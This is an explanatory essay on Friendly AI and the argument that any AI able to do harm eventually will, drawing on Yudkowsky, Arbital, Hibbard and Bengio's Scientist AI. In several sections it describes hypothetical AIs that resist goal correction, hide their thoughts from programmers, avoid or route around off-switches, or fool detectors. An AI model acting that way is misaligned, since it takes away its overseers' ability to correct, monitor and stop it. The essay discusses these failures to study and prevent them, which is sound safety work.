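# Friendly AI and the argument that any AI able to do harm eventually will

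## What the terms mean and how the argument runs

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it is. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term and wrote about the idea at nearly book length in 2001. One objection, the eventual-failure argument, is that an AI able to do serious harm will do it sooner or later, however well its builders designed it. The argument is similar in spirit to Murphy's law, the adage that anything that can go wrong will.

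People have responded to the argument in four ways. Some want an AI that would not do harm even if it could, and some want one that lacks the means to. Others conclude that nobody should build such a system. A fourth group expects failures and tries to keep them rare and recoverable, meaning people can still correct the system afterwards and repair most of the damage.

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, applied the term "Friendly AI" to "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This excludes a spam filter, which makes no plans. The definition sets no upper limit on how advanced a system can be, so Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false.

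Friendliness with a capital F is Yudkowsky's technical term for a quality of what an AI system does to people's lives, rather than the warmth or ease of use that "friendly" suggests in ordinary speech. He wrote that the term implies only "a set of external behaviors" that a person would roughly call friendly, not a copy of the human friendship instincts. An AI that runs a city's traffic and keeps accidents to a minimum could qualify even if it is curt, but charm could not qualify an AI that talks its users out of their savings.

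Yudkowsky acknowledged that the boundaries of Friendliness are unclear. Most cases of an AI killing a human would count as unFriendly, but he raised the case of a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked for it with informed consent. He also described a *perfect* Friendly AI as one that creates zero risk. He meant this as an ideal to picture before considering trade-offs, not as something engineers could deliver. The distinction matters because an argument that failure is certain in the long run most strongly undermines a promise of zero risk.

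### Cannot and will not

Suppose a small company uses an AI assistant to help with its payments. In one version, the assistant drafts invoices and answers questions but has no access to the bank accounts. In another, it has full access and never misuses it. The owner sees no money go missing in either case, but the reasons differ. The first assistant lacks the capability to steal, since it could not empty the accounts even if it tried. The second has the capability but lacks the motive, because nothing in its design or training disposes it to steal.

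The two arrangements also fail differently. The drafting assistant becomes dangerous when an employee gives it a password or when it persuades an employee to make a transfer. The paying assistant becomes dangerous if its disposition is not what its builders thought, or if it changes. It can also send money to the wrong account by mistake, so an AI that "will not" do harm has to be competent as well as well-disposed. Yudkowsky's Friendliness is mainly a "will not" property. He considered it cautious to assume that people cannot forcibly constrain an advanced AI.

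Shapiro (2016), in *Earliest Known Example of Specialized "Murphy's Law"*, traced an early relative of Murphy's law to an 1862 *Economist* article, which includes the line "all who can cheat will cheat, and all who do not cheat cannot cheat". If that were true, there would be no difference between people who can do wrong and people who will, and a clerk with keys to the safe who had not stolen from it would just not have found his chance yet. The article attributed this idea to lawyers without endorsing it, and explained that a lawyer "sees only the failures" of business and none of the contracts that were completed without trouble. A catalogue of AI accidents has the same gap, since few people file a report when nothing happens.

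### Murphy, Stapp and De Morgan

The usual story of Murphy's law begins in 1949 at Muroc Army Airfield in California, now Edwards Air Force Base. John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, was riding a rocket sled to test how much deceleration a human body can survive. Captain Edward Murphy, an engineer, supplied sensors for the harness. On one run they recorded nothing useful because a technician had wired them backwards, and Murphy remarked that if there was a wrong way to do the job, that technician would find it. Stapp is supposed to have passed the principle on to reporters at a press conference.

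The wiring fault seems to be real, but the rest of the story is shaky. In *The Fastest Man on Earth (Part 2 of 4)*, the filmmaker Nick Spark interviewed George Nichols, who managed the project for the aircraft company Northrop. In *The Fastest Man on Earth (Part 4 of 4)*, he compared Nichols's account with a taped radio interview with Murphy. Nichols remembered four gauges, a chimpanzee on the sled and a minor setback. Murphy remembered six gauges, Stapp on the sled and a costly mistake, and could not recall his own famous words. A computing glossary's entry for *Murphy's Law* puts the number of sensors at sixteen.

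Word historians also have doubts about the name. According to the etymological article *Murphy's Law* (2022), no researcher has found any trace of a press conference at which Stapp or his team mentioned the law. The first certain appearance in print is in a May 1951 monograph by the psychologist Anne Roe, in which a physicist mentions "Murphy's law" and says he heard it from an architect. Goranson (2026), in *minor Murphy's Law note*, used archive papers to identify the physicist as H. P. Robertson of Caltech and to show that the interview took place earlier in 1949 than the sled incident. If Goranson has the dates right, the name was already in use before Murphy's sensors failed, and it was a coincidence that the engineers at Muroc had a colleague called Murphy.

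The principle is older still, and the version that matters most for AI comes from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. Goranson (2011), in *correction RE*, found it in the *Athenaeum* of June 23, 1866: "what-ever can happen will happen if we make trials enough". De Morgan's *A Budget of Paradoxes, Volume I* gives the remark with data from sets of penny throws, each set ending at the first head. The French naturalist Buffon and three of De Morgan's correspondents each threw 2,048 sets, or 8,192 in all. The chance of exactly eight tails before the first head is 1 in 512, so theory predicts 16 such runs, and they got 17.

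Murphy's law lacks the condition that ends De Morgan's sentence, "if we make trials enough", and the known chance of tails that a penny has on every throw. One guess, from a posting on the American Dialect Society's mailing list also titled *Murphy's Law*, is that people took a limited statistical claim, applied it to misfortunes and dropped the statistical setting.

### The argument in numbered form

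The eventual-failure argument is strongest with De Morgan's conditions restored. "Failure" here means an event in which the system causes the harm its design was meant to prevent.

1. Serious harm lies within the system's capability.
2. In every period of use, the chance that the system fails, given that it has not failed yet, stays above some fixed number greater than zero.
3. Use never ends.
4. So the system is certain to fail at some point.

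Engineers call the chance in line 2 the hazard rate. If it never falls below *h*, the chance of getting through *n* periods without a failure is at most (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If the hazard rate is 1 in 10,000 per day, the cumulative risk, meaning the chance of at least one failure, is about 31 percent after ten years and 97 percent after a hundred.

The fourth line follows from the first three, but whether those three are true is a separate question, and the argument depends mostly on the hazard rate. That rate does not follow from capability. The paying assistant could empty the account on any day of the year, but this ability gives the owner no evidence of how often it will, whereas the shape of a penny gives a gambler some evidence of the odds of tails. Inferring "it will happen" from "it can happen" is a fallacy. Even a chance that always stays above zero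 is not enough, since if it shrinks fast enough, it may never add up to certainty.

Endless use is also an odd assumption for any one machine, because companies retire their software. A fairer version assumes that people will replace each system with a successor for as long as there are people. But then the lower bound on the hazard rate has to hold for every successor, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

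Even a certain failure does not settle what to do. To arrive at "do not build it", the argument needs two more lines:

5. One such failure is unacceptable, whatever good the system does in the meantime.
6. So people should not build the system.

A different argument with the same starting point shows how much depends on line 5. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher and so make the fall worse, so it would be kinder to refuse. They then suppose that an AI is certain to fail, that a more powerful AI does more damage when it first fails, and that safety measures delay the first failure until the AI is more powerful. It follows that people should withhold the safety measures. They present this as a puzzle about which premise to give up, but it also illustrates that the premise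 of certain failure can lead to either "do not build it" or "do not make it safer", depending on what else one believes.

People often accept activities that they know will sometimes fail. Airliners will crash again, but Cappelen and colleagues note broad agreement that the benefits of mass air travel outweigh the occasional crash. Some work on AI safety also accepts a chance of harm above zero. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The sketch limits the probability of harm without human malice to 1 in 20,000, split equally between mistakes and scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues its own aims. These figures are targets rather than measured probabilities, but a developer who works to such a target accepts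 some risk of harm.

The argument depends heavily on how bad an event must be to count as a failure. Cappelen and colleagues set the threshold at 10,000 deaths, and admit that the choice is delicate. If one payment to the wrong account counted as a failure, it would be easy to believe that the hazard rate has a floor, but absurd to claim that a single failure is unacceptable. At 10,000 deaths, nearly everyone will agree that a failure is unacceptable, but the floor needs evidence. It is a mistake to use the low threshold to show that failure is certain and the high one to show that it is intolerable, because the two claims are then about different kinds of event.

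The four responses to the argument differ in which lines they reject, if any. Building an AI without the means to do harm makes line 1 false. Building an AI that would not do harm even if it could is an attempt to make line 2 false, by reducing the hazard rate to zero or lowering it indefinitely. Those who want failures to be rare and recoverable can accept that failures will happen but deny that each one is unacceptable. Those who would build nothing accept every line.

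Someone can be very pessimistic about AI without accepting the argument. Yudkowsky later became very pessimistic, but he wrote in *AGI Ruin* that none of his case was "about anything being impossible in principle". He complained that nobody had a method offering even a significant chance that anyone would survive.

### Four readings of Murphy's law

The argument depends heavily on the hazard rate staying up. "Anything that can go wrong will" can be read in at least four ways as a reason to think it does, and these readings support the argument to very different degrees.

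Read as a statistical claim, the law is De Morgan's remark applied to accidents. Alfred Holt came close to this reading in the 1870s, when he wrote of steamships that whatever could fail on a voyage usually did in the end. The trials can be different events. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. That is unlikely, but there may be a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 1 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 63 percent. The eventual-failure argument needs this statistical reading, which works only if someone supplies the rate of failure.

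Engineers more often treat the law as a design rule and plan as if the part will fail. According to Baylor University's *J.P. Stapp* (2008), Stapp himself said the law meant thinking through all the possibilities before a test to avoid disaster. The standard illustration, from the glossary entry for *Murphy's Law*, is a two-pin plug. If it matters which way round the plug goes, the designer makes it asymmetrical instead of relying on a label. Cryptographers similarly assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because they want a method that still works if this happens, not because they think it likely.

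A rule of this kind includes no estimate of how probable failure is, and following it should make failure less probable. Nichols insisted to Spark that the original wording was "If it can happen, it will happen", and he considered it hopeful because engineers who can foresee a fault can guard against it. He took it as a reason to look for single points of failure and add backups. Holt had drawn nearly the opposite lesson, that backups are rarely available when wanted and that simplicity is safer, but neither man thought careful design was futile.

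A rare flaw is much more dangerous when something is searching for it. The trade magazine eWeek argued that Murphy's original remark was about people, whose "idiocy and evil" can cause failures that chance would not, so a system protected only against accidents is not safe from them. Yudkowsky, in *AI safety mindset*, compares the problem to computer security, where intelligent attackers look for any weakness. An AI smarter than its designers may likewise find routes to its goal that they never considered. If only one action in a billion would be disastrous, an AI choosing at random will almost never take it, but an AI looking for it may take it on the first day.

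But the adversarial reading applies only where there is an adversary. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes a finished AI that is working against its overseers from the training process that produced it. Training is not aimed at producing a hostile AI, so if half of the AIs it might produce were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half, and assuming the worst would be a mistake. The adversarial reading therefore gives a reason to expect failure from an AI that has bad motives or that hostile people can access, but no independent reason to think that an AI's motives will be bad.

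The last reading allows for AIs changing over time. A penny stays the same from throw to throw, but developers retrain an AI, connect it to new tools and give it new work, so last year's failure rate may be a poor guide to next year's. Cappelen and colleagues describe one way this could end badly. Suppose an AI's power to do harm and its power to keep people safe grow together and stay roughly matched. Random fluctuations will still put harm ahead now and then, and the later this first happens, the more powerful the AI will be and the worse the damage. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Even if Superman is ahead nearly all the time, one lapse is enough for disaster. The conclusion depends on the two powers staying close. If the power to keep people safe grows steadily faster, lapses become rarer and may stop. Change over time therefore supports a hazard rate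 that stays above some fixed level greater than zero only if something prevents safety's lead from growing.

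## The case for an AI that would not do harm even if it could

Yudkowsky in effect disputed the second line of the eventual-failure argument, which holds that the chance of failure never drops below some fixed level. He argued that an AI with no motive to do harm and the ability to correct its own mistakes might hold vast power for as long as people run it and never misuse it. His example was Gandhi, who could have chosen to become evil but had no reason to, because he cared about people and an evil Gandhi would have hurt them. A Friendly AI would likewise have full access to its own goals but would reject any change that made it dangerous. Yudkowsky used "wants" to mean the outcomes an AI's goal system ranks highest, and his design had no counterpart to pleasure or pain.

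### Why a weak or deceived AI is not enough

Suppose a company keeps an AI honest by telling it that auditors read every message it sends, when they read only one in fifty. This safeguard fails once the AI discovers the true figure, just as a lock fails once the AI learns to pick it. Yudkowsky ruled out safeguards that depend on an AI's ignorance or weakness because he expected AIs to improve far beyond human ability, perhaps very quickly. An AI could add hardware and rewrite its own code, and transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. He wrote that such safeguards might do very well for a while but "will fail utterly in the long term".

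So he accepted something like the eventual-failure argument for one class of safeguards. Those safeguards become more likely to fail as the AI improves. He thought a good motive was different because greater intelligence would help the AI act on it.

He assumed for planning purposes that people cannot forcibly constrain an AI, but he did not prove that every constraint must fail. He worried specifically about restraints written into the AI's own code: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." An AI that can rewrite itself will evaluate such code and keep it only if its goals favour keeping it, so safeguards need the AI's consent.

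### Conservative assumptions

Yudkowsky argued that a cautious forecast about AI is a poor basis for designing one. He compared the problem to planning a toll bridge. A planner making a conservative estimate of the bridge's income assumes that half as many people as expected will use it, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times as many as expected, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a forecaster sounds cautious when predicting slow progress and modest machines, but a designer should prepare for the most powerful AI that could result. A bridge built for tanks can also carry a minivan, and an AI that stays Friendly with enormous power would probably stay Friendly if it only controlled traffic lights.

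He set out the contrast in two tables. These are the main entries, reworded:

| What a designer might hope for | What Yudkowsky designed for |
|---|---|
| The AI improves itself over months or years, with human help | It goes from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, unaided |
| It has to cooperate with people to survive | It has its own advanced nanotechnology and no need to bargain |
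| Hardware and software are reliable | Hardware makes errors and software has bugs |
| People can read its thinking and confirm that it is Friendly | Its thinking is opaque, and it could probably hide unFriendly thoughts |
| It lacks the skill to rewrite its goals fully | It understands its goal system and can change any part |
| Among many AIs, serious harm would take a majority | One unFriendly AI among millions can do severe damage |
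| The programmers fully understand the problem | The programmers make fundamental philosophical errors |
| Someone can pull the plug on a bad first version | The first version must contain no unrecoverable error |

Yudkowsky prepared for the extreme case partly because of the number of lives at stake. A traffic-control AI could endanger a few million people, and a superintelligent one could endanger billions. With about six billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of six million. He did not think such calculations should settle the matter, but he thought stakes should count alongside probabilities when deciding what to prepare for. He also believed that a very fast rise to superintelligence was the most likely course of events, so he planned for one both because he expected it and to leave a safety margin.

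The entry on faulty hardware serves as a stress test for Friendliness. He reasoned that if a stray particle of radiation could end an AI's Friendliness by flipping one bit of memory, that Friendliness was probably too fragile to survive the AI's redesign of its own mind. Opaque thinking is a harsher condition, because the programmers cannot rely on looking inside the AI to check whether they have succeeded.

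Yudkowsky admitted that a designer can pile up conservative assumptions until the problem becomes impossible. He was not sure that any amount of programming or training would survive self-improvement if the AI was stupid enough when it began. A team that prepares for every assumption in the right-hand column may also finish after a team that prepares for none of them, a problem that bridge engineers seldom face.

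The last two entries seem to contradict each other, since people who make fundamental errors must produce a first version without any errors that are unrecoverable. Both can be true only if the AI can recover from its makers' mistakes, and most of the design is meant to make that possible.

### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky divided the work of building a Friendly AI into three problems. Content is building an AI that makes a particular decision correctly, acquisition is building one that can learn what is Friendly, and structure is building one that wants to learn it. For the payments assistant in the previous section, deciding whether to pay a suspicious invoice is a problem of content, and learning from the owner's corrections is a problem of acquisition. With the right structure, the assistant treats a correction as useful information about its job rather than as an obstacle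 to paying invoices.

He thought acquisition was probably the hardest of the three in absolute terms, but that researchers would have to solve most of it anyway, because an AI that cannot learn is not intelligent enough to need Friendliness. Structure was the problem specific to Friendly AI. He saw little point in long lists of prohibitions, since programmer error was "nearly certain" and any list would contain mistakes. A single wrong entry may be permanent unless the AI has a sound structure, which reduces such mistakes to small risks that the AI can help to repair.

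A mistaken goal may be permanent because an AI that is certain of its goals has reason to protect them. Suppose such an AI has three goals, and its programmers decide that one was a mistake and try to delete it. If the AI blocks the change, its later self will pursue all three goals instead of two. That outcome is better by the goals it has now, so it blocks the change, even without malice or an instinct for self-preservation.

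Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its goals as hypotheses, an approach he called external reference semantics. The AI's current goals would be its best estimate of what Friendliness is, so it would have no reason to defend them if it learned they were wrong. It would treat a programmer's objection as evidence about Friendliness.

He illustrated the difficulty with an AI whose programmer tells it to love its mommy and daddy. It decides to turn the universe into copies of them. The programmer objects, but the AI carries on because changing its goal would mean fewer copies. In a patched version, the AI's real goal is for the programmer to be satisfied with its goal system, so it proposes to rewire his brain to make him satisfied. A third version accepts the correction at once, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth has learned that it gets goals wrong. It judges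 that a ten-second delay would do less harm than transforming the Midwest by mistake, so it asks the programmer before acting.

The failure of the patched version shows why attaching probabilities to goals is not enough. Yudkowsky warned that if some signal from the programmers raises or lowers those probabilities, the AI's real goal may turn out to be producing the signal. He also thought that an AI would need some correct ideas about Friendliness at the start to find the rest, so the ability to correct errors reduces how much the programmers have to get right but does not eliminate it.

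### Layered mistake detection

A well-meaning AI could still injure someone by accident, for example by dropping a refrigerator out of a window. Yudkowsky wrote that to avoid this, the AI has to know that heavy objects fall and that falling objects injure people, have enough computing power to work out the consequences of letting go, and recognise that the action needs more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. People make that last judgement almost without noticing, but he feared that an AI without the brain's hardware for recognising patterns could be worse at it by several orders of magnitude. If it treated dropping the refrigerator as trivial, even a well-meaning AI that understood gravity would not stop to consider whether someone could be hurt.

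Checking every possible consequence of every possible action would take too much computing power, so he proposed checks in layers:

1. While it is inventing a plan, the AI runs cheap checks for local problems.
2. Once it has a complete plan, it checks whether any action might have large or irreversible effects. A crude measure such as the weight of matter affected would catch the refrigerator.
3. If so, it widens its "predictive horizon", meaning how far it looks for consequences.
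4. It then checks whether those consequences are bad, before it acts.

The checks that take a lot of computation run once, on the finished plan, instead of on every alternative the AI considered. Yudkowsky called this an interim measure, because thinking about a danger afterwards only partly makes up for ignoring it while planning. He also named a gap in it, autonomic blindness. An AI that would never decide to wipe a section of its memory might do it through a million tiny decisions, each too small to trigger a check. He did not expect any AI capable of harming even one person to have this fault, but he chose not to rely on this.

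He also argued that honest mistakes are among the least frightening kinds of error, because an AI that still wants to be Friendly will trace a mistake to its source and make it less likely to recur, and because mistakes in general become rarer as intelligence grows. He expected programmers to see about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that breached Friendliness, and several dozen blatant catastrophic breaches before one that escaped notice. This matters to the eventual-failure argument because it gives a reason for the hazard rate to fall over time.

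The numbers were guesses, though, and Yudkowsky described a "Nightmare Scenario" in which the order reverses. A young AI makes an innocent error that collapses its whole goal system, and the programmers miss it. By then the AI is clever enough to hide the fault but not yet clever enough to find it itself. The reassurance also applies only to mistakes in carrying out a good goal. An AI with a bad goal will make fewer mistakes as it grows more intelligent too, but that does not make it safe.

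### Ethical injunctions

Yudkowsky used "injunction" to mean a rule that is followed without working out the odds each time, such as always leaving early for the airport because missing a flight is far worse than waiting for one. An *ethical* injunction also allows no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break it wrongly than rightly. He compared it to the maxim that the end does not justify the means. People who have decided that it does in their case have usually been mistaken, so feeling justified is poor evidence of being right.

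His main example was a rule that young AIs must never try to conceal their actions or thoughts from their programmers. The argument for it uses conditional probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of young AIs have faulty goals, and that another 0.1 percent are sound but have programmers who are about to damage them by mistake. Suppose also that half of each group conclude that they should hide something, and that no other AIs do. Then 0.5 percent of all young AIs reach that conclusion because they are faulty, and 0.05 percent because they are right. An AI that reaches this conclusion should put the chance that it is faulty at about 91 percent, however convincing it finds its own reasons.

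A sound AI can do this calculation in advance, which gives it a motive to help the programmers guard against its future self. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI and the programmers build a "poor man's flight recorder", which would write a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to storage that the AI cannot alter. He said that an AI that turned bad would leave a record of its intention to hide something, provided that the intention appears at the level of thought being recorded, a person can recognise it, and it is recorded before the AI hides anything.

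The injunction does little by itself once something has gone badly wrong. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that has stopped being Friendly probably won't care about the injunction, and that an AI Friendly enough to obey it may not need it. Most of its value lies in the safeguards that a sound AI helps to build before that happens.

He also wanted the rule to lapse eventually, since he could imagine circumstances in which a vastly wiser AI ought to keep something from its programmers. But a faulty AI might wrongly conclude that it was wise enough to ignore the rule, so he proposed that the rule expire only when the AI's intelligence is well above the human level. He thought an AI could judge this honestly because self-flattery is a bias that evolved in humans, and programmers would have no reason to build it in. This is less reassuring for AIs trained on human writing, because they could learn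 self-flattery from it.

### The omnipotence test

Fifteen years later, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) condensed much of this into a question about any AI design: would the result be bad if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose? If so, the programmers have written an AI that would hurt people if it weren't too weak to do so, and they should write something else.

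He compared the attitude he wanted to that of rocket engineers. Suppose NASA discovered that a certain alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and make its engines explode. The engineers would call this a major bug even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because software that can blow up the rocket under even one arrangement of the planets has a general flaw, which the rare case merely exposed.

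An AI can pass the test by noticing that something strange has happened and shutting itself down safely, so it does not need to use unlimited power well, or at all. A design that relies on programmers to notice sudden gains in ability and press a pause button fails, because it works only if the gain is slow enough for a person to react. A design in which the AI itself detects any new ability and waits for approval before using it would pass. An AI that acts only on kinds of plan its users have already approved might also pass, because it would not be allowed to act on the new options that its power gave it.

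The test is a thought experiment because nobody can make an AI omnipotent. A design passes only if its builders understand it well enough to predict its behaviour in conditions they can never create. The rocket engineers could find the fault by reading their software, but it is much harder to know whether an AI has such a fault if its thinking is opaque, as Yudkowsky told designers to assume.

The test is a special case of a broader rule. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, designers should build an AI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If the AI has an off-switch, they should think first about making an AI that wants the switch to exist, and only then about guarding it. Building an AI that looks for ways to escape and then blocking every exit is like building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to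 cool the toast. It also makes safety depend on the AI not finding a way out.

The principle still allows developers to confine an AI as a second line of defence. A nuclear power station has a concrete containment shell, but its operators still work to prevent a meltdown. Similarly, developers should keep a new AI off the internet but design it as though it might get online at any moment.

Nobody knew how to carry this out. An AI with the job of fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot fetch coffee while it is off. Arbital traces what happens when designers patch the problem:

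- If they make the AI want an off-switch to exist, it will want nobody to press it.
- If they make it want people to press the switch whenever they wish to, it will want them not to wish to.
- If they make it want to shut down once someone presses the switch, it may first build a helper to finish the errand.
- If they try to stop it thinking about the switch, they run into the fact that the switch is real, and an accurate picture of the world will tend to include it.

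The page describes implementing the principle as "a major open problem", which is a serious gap in a plan whose first safeguard is an AI that accepts correction.

A commenter on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, whom another commenter calls Paul, thought the test might ask for too much. Many AI systems consist of interacting parts, and the world may contain many AIs that keep one another in check. He wrote that it would be nice if everything stayed safe even when one part became omniscient and the others did not, but that this "seems pretty ambitious". He did not expect large gaps in power to develop unnoticed in normal operation, and he thought designers could say fairly precisely how small the gaps needed to be.

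The reply was an emphatic yes. If a system becomes unsafe when part A gets much smarter than part B, its designers should have made it detect the gap and then limit A or shut down. It also raised the question of what would keep the system safe if the gap did open. A further comment pointed out that Paul had said the scenario was unlikely, not that it was safe.

The two sides disagreed about how to handle a danger that is possible but improbable. Paul's approach resembles a load limit on a bridge, and is reasonable if someone can measure the load and show that it stays below the limit. The reply does not require estimating the gap, but it depends heavily on the detector, which has to work just when one part of the system has become clever enough to fool the others.

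### Hibbard's criticism

Everything so far assumes that the builders want a Friendly AI. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this was the theory's basic mistake. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers belonging to wealthy organisations, which would choose the AIs' values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency to enforce it. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected such regulations to be unworkable, and had relied on the most advanced projects attracting the researchers best able to handle the problem. Hibbard objected that this meant trusting in good intentions, which he thought history showed to be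 unwise.

His other main complaint was that the theory left its key terms undefined. It required an AI that could tell "valid" changes to its goals from "mistaken" ones, but gave no rigorous standard for either word. Only a superintelligent AI would understand human minds well enough to define Friendliness fully, and until one existed, the programmers would decide what the AI learned. An organisation could therefore define the terms to suit itself.

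Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re*, a message sent the next day, answered that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger lies in doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it a fair set that represented humanity as a whole. The hard part was making an AI that kept any intended values at all. People who fought over whose values to install without solving that problem were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He also doubted that regulators could tell from a design whether it was safe, and he saw no way to enforce Friendliness on builders who opposed it. He conceded the point about undefined terms, calling the 2001 theory "confessedly incomplete".

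Hibbard was right about who would own the machines, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the most capable systems. Yudkowsky's reply is strongest if nobody can yet control what a powerful AI pursues, because a greedy builder and a generous one then risk the same accident. The reply is weaker once builders have that control, because a builder able to choose fair values might not choose them. Yudkowsky's belief that nobody able to master the problem would use the solution for something "small and mean" was a guess about character. Hibbard had identified a way for an AI to do harm even if it works exactly as its owners intend.

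### Errors and failures

In the eventual-failure argument, an error in an AI's design counts as a failure only if it leads to harm. Yudkowsky was nearly certain that errors would occur, but he still hoped to avoid disaster by a wide margin because the AI and its programmers would find and fix them first. This is a real answer to the claim that the hazard rate must stay up, since a system that removes the cause of each mistake could become safer every year.

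The answer covers only errors that leave the AI correctable. Telling an AI that it has misjudged an invoice helps only if it still treats objections as information. The layered checks and the ethical injunctions all belong to the same goal system, so one flaw there could defeat them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A record the AI cannot alter gives some outside protection, but Yudkowsky treated such measures as backup. The design defeats the eventual-failure argument only if the chance of a flaw in the goal system shrinks towards zero as the AI changes and successors replace it. He gave reasons to think that it could, but no estimate of how fast and no working system to measure.

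Yudkowsky wrote that "nothing in this world is perfectly safe," but he argued that trying to build Friendly AI was less dangerous than the alternatives, including not trying. One alternative was for everyone to give up AI, which he considered nearly impossible. He said he would like to see the world give up nuclear weapons as a test case before he believed it could give up AI.

His institute, which published the 2001 book as the Singularity Institute and is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later changed course. It began to scale back its technical research in late 2020, and MIRI (2024) explained that such work, its own and others', had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". In a strategy update earlier that year, MIRI (2024) said its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understand it far better. It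 considered this plan very unlikely to succeed but better than any other it knew of. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book-length warning in 2025, and a year later Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) were still appealing for help in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even so, MIRI has not adopted the view that a Friendly AI is impossible, and it said in the strategy update that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy.

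## The case for an AI that lacks the means to do harm

Yudkowsky looked for an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, but others would rather not hand over the power. If a system cannot do serious harm, the first premise of the eventual-failure argument is false, and the system's motives and how long people run it do not matter. Chemical engineers have long removed hazards in this way.

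### What you don't have can't leak

In 1974 an explosion wrecked a chemical plant at Flixborough in England. It prompted Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI to give a lecture a few years later called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He advised getting rid of a dangerous substance where possible, instead of relying on equipment and procedures to contain it. Engineers call this inherently safer design, and the idea is much older than their industry. *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, an article for chemical engineers, gives the example of building a village on high ground rather than by the river with dikes to manage the floods.

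The best-known chemical example is Bhopal in India, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. The plant made the gas, methyl isocyanate, in one step and used it up in a later one. Storing it in between was convenient but unnecessary. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* quotes Kletz as saying that without the storage, a broken pipe could have released a few kilograms at most, whereas the tank could release a hundred tons.

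Engineers who favour this approach accept something like the eventual-failure argument for safeguards. Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, recommended removing hazards because "bolt-on" protection "can and does fail". If a safety valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, a company with a thousand such valves should expect about one failure a year, however good its engineers are. A failed valve can't release a hazardous chemical that the company no longer keeps.

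Keeping less of a dangerous substance, unlike keeping none, still allows leaks, but it limits their size. If the Bhopal plant had kept only a small stock, pipes would still have broken from time to time, and over enough years a small leak would have been nearly certain. But a hundred-ton leak would have been impossible, because the plant would never have held that much. The eventual-failure argument depends on a failure so bad that nobody could accept it, and a small enough stock rules that failure out while allowing lesser ones. The owner of the payments assistant could limit the harm in the same way by giving it an account that holds only enough for one week's bills.

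### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a detailed AI version of this idea called Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and predicts events but has no goals of its own. The paper's lead author, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is one of the pioneers of modern neural networks.

The case for Scientist AI, a proposed design, rests on the claim that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Removing any one of the three should prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it is meant to have no goals and can only answer questions, so that if one restriction fails, the other still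 holds.

It has two parts. The first, the world model, produces theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and gives each a weight. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and if it is short, and each extra bit needed to write it down halves its weight. In symbols, for a theory *T* that takes *L* bits to state, and data *D*:

P(*T* given *D*) is proportional to P(*D* given *T*) × 2⁻ᴸ

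The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. Ideally it would work out what every theory predicts and average the predictions using the weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two theories about a new drug fit the trial results equally well, but one is shorter by one bit, so it gets a weight of two thirds and the other gets one third. The shorter theory puts a patient's risk of liver damage at 1 percent and the longer one puts it at 40 percent, so the weighted average is 14 percent. An ordinarily trained neural network might settle on the shorter theory and report 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues consider such overconfidence a safety hazard. Averaging also helps with ambiguous instructions, because an action that is dangerous under one plausible reading will be rated as risky even if it is harmless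 under another.

No computer can average over every possible theory, so the inference machine would be a neural network that approximates that average. It could learn from examples that the world model generates. The board game Go shows why this might work. Its rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network, and the program AlphaGo surpassed human players by learning from games generated under those rules.

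Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect that such a system would not try to influence the world:

- Its training rewards accurate probabilities. Given the data and the weights, each question has one correct answer, so a perfectly trained system has no room to choose an answer for its effects. A chess program, by contrast, prefers winning to losing.
- It keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it cannot carry a plan forward.
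- It treats what people write as evidence to explain. If someone writes that AI will never surpass humans, the system asks why the person wrote it and, separately, whether it is true. It can therefore model liars without learning to imitate them.
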